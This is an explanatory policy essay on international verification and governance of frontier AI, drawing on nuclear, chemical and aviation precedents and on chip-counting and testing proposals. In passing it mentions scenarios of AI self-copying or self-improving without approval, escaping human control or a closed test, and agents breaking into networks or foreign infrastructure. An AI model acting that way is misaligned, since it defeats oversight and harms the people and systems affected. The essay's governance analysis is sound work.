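Government scientists can do things that a panel cannot, such as test a model before release. Their work has also produced the clearest results, including OpenAI's repair of security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and the British warning to organisations after the Zero Energy tests.

Britain quickly built a team of AI researchers. When the investor Ian Hogarth took over the taskforce that became UK AISI in June 2023, the responsible department had one full-time frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. By the end of October, the taskforce's researchers had about 150 years of experience between them. It hired from universities and developers, and could offer work that no single company could, such as testing several competitors' unreleased models.

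Government institutes could not match AI companies' pay. In 2025 UK AISI advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, high for the British civil service. Anthropic was commonly offering researchers more than $300,000 before shares, and the Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average share award that year at about $1.5 million per employee. At that average, CAISSI's entire annual budget would not cover the share awards of seven OpenAI employees. Companies also recruit researchers early in their careers. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry hired about 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

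Government bodies therefore recruit people who care about the work and accept lower pay for a few years. Some arrive with shares in the companies they will test. A tester who keeps shares in Heron's developer profits if Heron passes, so a government should require new recruits to sell such shares or stay away from that company's models.

Short stays are expensive because if a tester needs six months to learn the job and leaves after two years, a quarter of the salary goes on learning, compared with an eighth if the tester stays for four. Losing a senior scientist does more harm, because that person also attracts recruits and knows whom to call at each developer. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, has since co-founded an organisation called Resolution. ABC News also reports departures at CAISSI, but nobody has shown that they caused the centre to stop publishing its reports.

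### Pugwash and the International Dialogues

Scientists sometimes keep talking to each other when their governments do not. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. Twenty-two scholars from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957, and the conferences have continued since. Participants attend as individuals and talk in private, so they can try out an idea without committing their governments to it.

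Historians credit the Pugwash meetings with helping to prepare the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. The case for their influence on the 1972 treaty is more persuasive. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because defending one's cities seemed obviously good to him. American scientists kept making the argument to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and similar meetings, and five years later the Soviet Union accepted strict limits. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in 1999 that such contacts changed Soviet policy when the scientists could reach their leaders.

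However, the cost and poor performance of missile defences gave both governments other reasons to agree. Pugwash also had failures. In 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground tests, but the two governments could not agree on inspections, and the treaty they signed the next year left underground testing legal.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began near Oxford in October 2023, are the closest equivalent for AI. Bengio and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell convened them with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. At the second meeting, in Beijing in 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" for AI. For example, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, and none should help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. By July 2025, there had also been meetings in Venice and Shanghai.

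No official agreement can yet be traced to the Dialogues. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but no public evidence connects this to the scientists' meetings. The Dialogues have run for only three years, and Pugwash was six years old when governments signed the first treaty linked to it. But the Dialogues have a disadvantage that Pugwash lacked, because their leading figures are mostly university scientists and the most advanced models belong to companies. Several early Pugwash participants had worked on the bomb and advised their governments on it. The Dialogues' ideas can still spread in other ways. For instance, Yao and Zhang are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*.

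### The halt before Asilomar

In July 1974, 11 scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for antibiotic resistance or from tumour viruses might escape and spread. As far as anyone knows, laboratories around the world complied, though no law required them to.

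In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should happen next. They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter containment for greater risks. Low-risk work needed little more than good laboratory practice, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. They kept the most dangerous experiments off limits.

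The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into official guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke them. Within a few years it began to relax them because experiments showed that the risks were lower than scientists had feared. Finding this out seems well worth the seven-month delay, although some biologists concluded that the halt had been a mistake. The guidelines seem to have worked well partly because officials could loosen them easily.

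Asilomar did not deal with deliberate misuse. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union sent scientists to the meeting while it was setting up a secret weapons programme that would use the techniques discussed there.

### Why AI has had no Asilomar

Developers borrow the idea of matching precautions to danger in their safety frameworks, but AI has had no comparable halt, and the conditions are very different.

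| | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the leading work | Mostly universities and public institutes | A few companies |
| Cost of taking part | Within reach of an ordinary laboratory | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more per model |
| Cost of a short halt | Some delayed publications | Possibly customers, investors and a technical lead |
| Who can enforce rules | Public bodies that pay for the research | Regulators and courts with limited powers |
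| State of opinion | Dispute over the risk, but agreement to postpone | Dispute over the risk and over whether a halt would help |

Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists in the 1970s could speak freely because most worked for public institutions, and that this was no longer true of many biologists. A halt in AI would be easier to arrange in one respect, because it would need the consent of perhaps six companies instead of hundreds of laboratories. But each company has much more to lose than a laboratory did. If a seven-month halt cost Heron's developer a tenth of its $68 billion annual revenue, the company would lose $6.8 billion.

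The closest attempt at a halt came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter in which it asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, that July.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety publicly criticized a single company, Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors and employees, and of lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. The signers include winners of the Nobel Prize and the Fields Medal. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also names Guillaume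 Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, a prominent supporter of faster AI development. Several leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, signed as well.

Such a broad coalition attracts attention, but its members could agree on little beyond their distrust of Anthropic. The 2026 statement contains no specific request, and most of its signers have no influence over what Anthropic trains. Berg's letter, by contrast, named particular experiments and went to the people who could stop them.

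The statement did not stop Anthropic from going public the next day and raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. One day was hardly enough time to change investors' minds, and the statement may have more effect on legislators later. It had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. In May 2023 the same organisation published a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed. Eight days later the British government announced the summit that was later held at Bletchley. Ministers were already discussing the risks with those companies, so the warning was at most one influence among several.

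Some scientists now act as both assessors and critics. Thomas Dietterich, a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, and Stephen Casper, one of its writers, both signed the November statement. A minister who likes Anthropic could cite their signatures to dismiss the report as partisan. Barring critics from assessments would be worse, because it would teach scientists to keep quiet about their findings. Contributors could instead declare the public campaigns they have joined, just as they should declare any money from developers.

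## Which practices from nuclear, chemical and aviation security could work for AI across borders?

Scientists from rival countries can agree on what is dangerous, but only governments can promise one another to limit it. Each government will then want evidence that the others are keeping the promise. States have partly solved this problem for nuclear material, chemical weapons and airliners by finding something in each case that outsiders could check without learning every secret.

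### Counting plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states with civilian nuclear programmes are not using them to make bombs. A state under full safeguards declares all its nuclear material. Inspectors compare the operator's records with what they find, measure samples, put numbered seals on containers and install cameras.

Nuclear inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. A state could turn separated plutonium into a weapon within weeks, so inspectors aim to notice a loss of that size within about a month.

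To find a loss, inspectors take the amount a plant held at the last count, add what has arrived, subtract what has left and compare the result with what is there now. This works well for sealed containers, but a large plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel may handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. A 1% measurement error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors at such plants also depend on the seals and cameras.

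Inspectors can also miss material that a state never declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and test dust for traces of undeclared work, but states can choose whether to sign it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 made full safeguards compulsory only for members without nuclear weapons. The United States and China accept inspections only at civilian sites they offer. These two countries would be the most important to inspect for AI, so the NPT is a weak precedent. A closer one is the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's missile factories.

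The IAEA also runs voluntary reviews of how well states guard their nuclear sites. A state invites a team of foreign specialists, who compare its rules and some of its sites with international guidance and give it a confidential report. The IAEA has carried out more than 100 since 1995. The United States hosted one in 2013 and China in 2017, so both have let foreigners examine security at sensitive sites when they could control what the visitors saw.

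### Inspecting private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is closer to AI in one respect, because most of the sites that inspectors visit belong to private companies. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step, so a plant that makes more than a tonne a year must declare its production. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit a selection of declared plants, usually at two to five days' notice.

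Companies can protect trade secrets by covering equipment or negotiating which rooms inspectors enter. Inspectors can also set their instruments to report only whether a sample contains a listed chemical, so they don't learn the recipe for a company's new pesticide.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection almost anywhere at very short notice. No member has done so, probably because a failed accusation would be embarrassing and might provoke a counter-accusation. The convention also did not stop Syria, which joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons, according to OPCW investigators.

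The chemical industry helped write these rules. American manufacturers advised the negotiators, opened plants for trial inspections and lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. They wanted to distance themselves from poison gas. They also stood to lose sales, because members had to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out. The industry estimated that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join.

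American pharmaceutical companies, by contrast, lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets, as Belfield notes. The United States rejected the inspection plan in 2001, and the convention still has no inspectors. AI developers' secrets are at least as valuable as a drug company's, so governments would be wise to involve developers early and give them a commercial reason to accept inspection.

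### Refusing permission to land

Oversight of civil aviation relies more on access to markets. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, states agree on common standards for aircraft, crews and airports through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Each state certifies its own airlines, and other states generally accept its certificates if that state meets the standards. Since 1999, ICAO has also audited states, for example by checking whether a regulator has enough qualified inspectors.

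ICAO can't ground aircraft, but its member countries can restrict foreign airlines. The United States rates other countries' aviation regulators, and airlines from a country whose regulator fails cannot open new routes to the United States. The European Union publishes a list of banned airlines. After ICAO found serious weaknesses in Thailand's regulator in 2015, the United States downgraded the country and did not restore its rating until 2025. Such restrictions take business away from a country's airlines, which gives its government good reason to act on a critical report it might otherwise ignore.

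Aviation can also learn from pilots' confidential reports, but countries enforce the international standards by refusing access to aircraft that don't meet them. Enforcement is fairly easy because an aircraft has to land somewhere, and officials can inspect it at the airport.

### What outsiders could check in AI

Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to plutonium. Belfield estimates that the best AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips, and many steps in making them depend on one to three companies. By comparison, each item under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Large data centres are also easy to see from space and use as much electricity as a city.

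| Regime | What outsiders check | Closest thing in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Quantity and location of material | Advanced chips and data centres | Chips do not reveal what they computed, and weights copy in hours |
| Chemical weapons | Whether a plant makes listed chemicals | Whether a data centre trains a very large model | No agreed instrument gives a simple yes or no |
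| Civil aviation | Whether a state supervises its airlines | Whether a state supervises its developers | Users can download a model without its passing a border post |

A simple calculation gives a rough "significant quantity" of chips. Suppose training Heron takes 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, or about 3 × 10^21 in 90 days. Heron's developer would need roughly 32,000 of them for that long, and an inspector could hardly overlook a building with that many chips.

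This number falls much faster than the quantity of plutonium needed for a bomb. If better methods halve the required computing power every eight months, a developer could match Heron two years later with about 4,000 of the same chips. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each change would bring more data centres under inspection.

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold Heron's weights. Chip counting could therefore help states control who trains the largest models, but it would do little to control who runs a stolen or published one.

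### The state of verification

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) ranks four types of verification method from most to least feasible: customs and financial intelligence, remote sensing, inspections, and hardware-based methods such as special features inside chips. The easier methods reveal less. Customs records can show that a country bought 50,000 chips, and a satellite with an infrared camera can show that a data centre is running, but neither can show whether the chips are secretly training a model or running a busy chatbot.

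A registry would make chips easier to count. Belfield suggests giving each advanced chip a unique ID and recording every sale. The registry could start with reports from six companies. Inspectors could then check a random sample. If a country had diverted 1% of its registered chips, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, however many chips the country had. But the sample would not include chips that the country had smuggled in or made itself. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had illegally exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

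A chip's response time can also help prove where it is. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. A signal travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond through optical fibre and has to go there and back, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres. Its owner can delay the answer but can't make the signal travel faster. A fast answer can therefore confirm that the chip is near the trusted computer, while a slow one is only a reason to investigate.

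Nvidia has built software of this kind and demonstrated it privately in 2025, which is evidence that location checks can run on commercial chips. But the company presented it as optional for customers, and a smuggler would presumably not install it.

Finding out what a chip is doing is harder. Belfield describes a proposal in which inspectors would send puzzles to chips at random. A chip that answered late might be busy with an undeclared training run. The inspectors would learn that the chip was in use but nothing about the model, much as the OPCW's instruments can detect a listed chemical without revealing a recipe. Other proposed features would limit how many chips can work together, or stop a chip from working without regular permission from an outside authority.

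Scholefield and colleagues find that these hardware methods need more research and that governments might have to replace or refit chips already in use. A remote off switch would also worry buyers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any. China would be even less likely to trust chips designed with such controls, unless its own engineers could inspect them.

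### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield proposes four institutions that would build on one another. The first is national regulation based on computing power, with checks before training and release. The second is an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would set safety standards, monitor whether states and companies followed them, and help more countries benefit from AI. The IAEA similarly offers help with peaceful nuclear technology, which gives states without nuclear weapons a reason to belong.

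The agency would grow gradually out of cooperation between national testing institutes. At first it might only check whether companies had published the documents they promised. Remote monitoring would come later, followed by visits to data centres. Belfield points out that the IAEA's standard inspection agreement dates from the early 1970s, well over a decade after the agency began.

Critics of this idea argue that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, that software is too intangible to inspect and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield answers that tests can produce the missing evidence, that training needs enormous physical equipment and that most assessments judge the IAEA a success. The point about equipment applies to training but not to finished models. The point about tests is too optimistic, because governments that see the same results can still disagree about whether a danger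 justifies slowing their own companies.

Belfield's third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would give states a reason to accept inspection. Members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that met the agency's standards, as the NPT makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports. The agreement would need only a few members at first, because the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country could not buy one large stock and then leave.

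Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and look unfair to countries without their own suppliers, and that it could increase tension with China. But American export controls already have these drawbacks, and they don't let China get better chips by behaving more safely.

The reward may be less attractive to China than Belfield hoped. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Nvidia's H200 is still the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. He described a "paucity of orders" as China tries to build its own chips, though he thinks Chinese manufacturers are many years behind. An offer of H200s would therefore win little cooperation. A better chip might win more, but it would also strengthen a rival. The offer will lose value as Chinese chips improve,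 so the United States has limited time to use it.

Controls also have to cover rented chips, because a developer can train a model in another country's data centre. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that in November the United States moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips.

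The fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, which let allies share costs and technology but became notorious for delays and overspending. Governments could supervise one shared data centre more easily than several competing ones. But the project would give a few governments and companies a great deal of power, and Belfield rates it as less feasible than leaving development to private companies or a single state.

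Belfield considers a joint US-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable and expects the international agency would probably also start without China. An agency of American allies could still improve its members' standards, but it could not tell them whether a Chinese laboratory was training a dangerous system. American developers would also keep citing Chinese competition as an argument against restraint.

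### A conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would have to include both the United States and China. Developers could train a model beyond a certain amount of computation only under close supervision. Public testing institutes would periodically examine the model's internal workings during training, and approved private auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the developer's government would have to enforce a pause. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power they used. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models.

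How hard a threshold is to police depends on where it is set. The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. One H100 chip could reach the lowest in about a month, so inspectors would have to track individual chips in offices and universities. Reaching the highest would take about 3,200 chips three months, which is much easier to police. Scholefield and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the testing institutes.

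The institutes would also have to decide when a risk was unacceptable, although UK AISI has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A pause based on a disputed test would be very expensive, and the developer's government would be under pressure to reject the result. The treaty could reduce this problem by listing in advance a few results that require a pause, such as a model's escape from a closed test. The list would miss unforeseen dangers, but governments would find it harder to dispute rules they had already agreed to.

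An American institute would probably not let Chinese officials inspect the internals of an American model, so each country would test its own models and ask the others to trust the results. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home. It concludes that enforceable agreements are not politically viable for either country at present.

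Some researchers therefore prefer voluntary standards and smaller agreements, which governments can adopt without years of negotiation. Supporters of a treaty can reply that a country will ignore voluntary standards when it thinks doing so can give it a decisive lead. Scholefield and colleagues cite a study that found treaties more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and could be enforced. An AI treaty would be more likely to work if members limited trade in AI products with countries that stayed out, as members of the chemical weapons treaty did with chemicals.

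### The testing network

The nearest thing to an international AI agency in 2026 is a network of national testing bodies. UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network has no inspectors and no authority over developers.

Its members began in November 2024 by testing the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so no country had to share a company's secrets. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a second exercise on whether models follow safety rules in different languages. A third, described in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), tested AI agents for problems such as fraud,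 weak cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information.

Common methods matter because small differences in a test can produce very different results. Suppose Heron has a 20% chance of breaking into a test network on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a 20% success rate, while one that allows ten will find that Heron gets in at least once 89% of the time. Their governments might mistake this difference in testing for a disagreement about Heron.

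The United States did not take part in either 2025 exercise. But it remains a member of the network, and its testing centre hosted a meeting in San Diego that December where members reached a preliminary consensus on automated tests. NIST (2026) says the centre will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the network has refocused on the science of testing. Britain now coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The narrower purpose probably makes it easier for the current American administration to take part, but it moves the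 network further from the agency that Belfield hoped it would become.

### Summits, the UN and China's proposals

The AI summits have changed in a similar way. The first, at Bletchley Park in 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit, and both the United States and China signed its declaration. The 2025 meeting in Paris was called the AI Action Summit, and the 2026 meeting in India was called the AI Impact Summit. At Seoul in 2024, governments planned to propose common thresholds for severe risks before the Paris meeting, but that meeting produced none. The summits have been better at getting companies to make promises than at getting governments to set limits.

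The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets every country discuss the subject. But Chatham House warns that the need for consensus tends to limit agreements to what nobody objects to, and the UN cannot overrule a powerful member. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights is the first binding treaty on AI, but it does not provide for inspections of frontier models.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. The November 2026 report by Qiao and colleagues, published through the China-based World Internet Conference, recommends coordinated safety tests, incident reporting and checks on whether developers keep their commitments. Its contributors include European safety researchers and staff of Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, but it does not represent any government's position.

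These proposals are a useful starting point, but they don't show that China would accept inspections, because it is easy to support verification in general. It would be stronger evidence if China let foreign specialists into one of its own data centres, but neither China nor the United States has offered such access.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety. Former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) thought the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. In September the two governments set up a regular dialogue, agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

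The published terms are brief. The White House did not define what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, welcomed the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement is broader than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it would be very hard to verify. Governments can count missile silos in satellite images, but those images don't show whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation before approving it.

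Trump and Xi remained far apart on regulation. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (IANS, 2026, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that chips and export controls also remained in dispute.

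### What states could adopt now

States could expand shared testing immediately, because the network of institutes already exists and the work reveals few secrets. Its members could publish a common test of models' hacking ability and have several institutes run it on the same downloadable model. China, which is outside the network, could run the test on that model too and compare results. A detailed hacking test could help a hostile state improve its own models, so members should keep the most dangerous tasks to themselves.

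The incident channel also needs no new law, but governments would need to define which incidents it covers. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that risked detonating a nuclear weapon. An AI version could cover an agent entering another country's critical infrastructure, or the theft of model weights that could help someone attack either country. If one of Heron's agents got into a Chinese power company, an American official could explain that the intrusion was an accident and supply the technical details needed to shut the agent out.

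A Chinese official might reasonably suspect that the "accident" was an excuse for spying, so those details would matter more than the explanation. Governments could also use the channel only to warn of incidents they knew about. OpenAI took about eight weeks to connect the early signs with the attack on Hugging Face, and a hotline could not have warned anyone during that time. The other side might also not answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

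Peer review would take a little longer to arrange. Britain and Japan could send specialists to examine how the American testing centre protects developers' secrets, and then invite Americans to examine their own institutes. This would be easier than inspecting a company, and it would address developers' fear that thieves will target government computers. Allied governments could later review security at the data centre of a company that volunteers, without seeing model weights. The nuclear reviews of 2013 and 2017 suggest that the United States and China might eventually accept something similar, though probably not while they are accusing each other of stealing technology.

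Allies could also hold a trial inspection, as chemical companies did before the Chemical Weapons Convention. A developer might declare how it had used 1,000 chips over a month, and foreign inspectors would try to confirm the declaration without learning anything about the model. If they failed, negotiators would know not to base a treaty on that method.

Other practices depend on decisions that leaders have so far rejected or avoided. A chip registry is technically feasible, but using it to reward safe behaviour would require the United States to treat chip sales as part of a safety agreement. The European Union can already restrict or recall a model, so the aviation practice of excluding unsafe products has a legal basis there, but excluding all of a country's models would risk a trade war with the United States. Routine inspections and a duty to pause after a bad result would require both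 the United States and China to accept limits on their own developers.

Chatham House thinks serious international rules may come only after a crisis. The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 is a partial precedent. The Soviet Union admitted the accident two days later, only after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Within five months, states adopted a convention requiring early warning of nuclear accidents. A binding convention on nuclear power plant safety took until 1994, and its members agreed only to review one another's reports, not to accept compulsory inspections.
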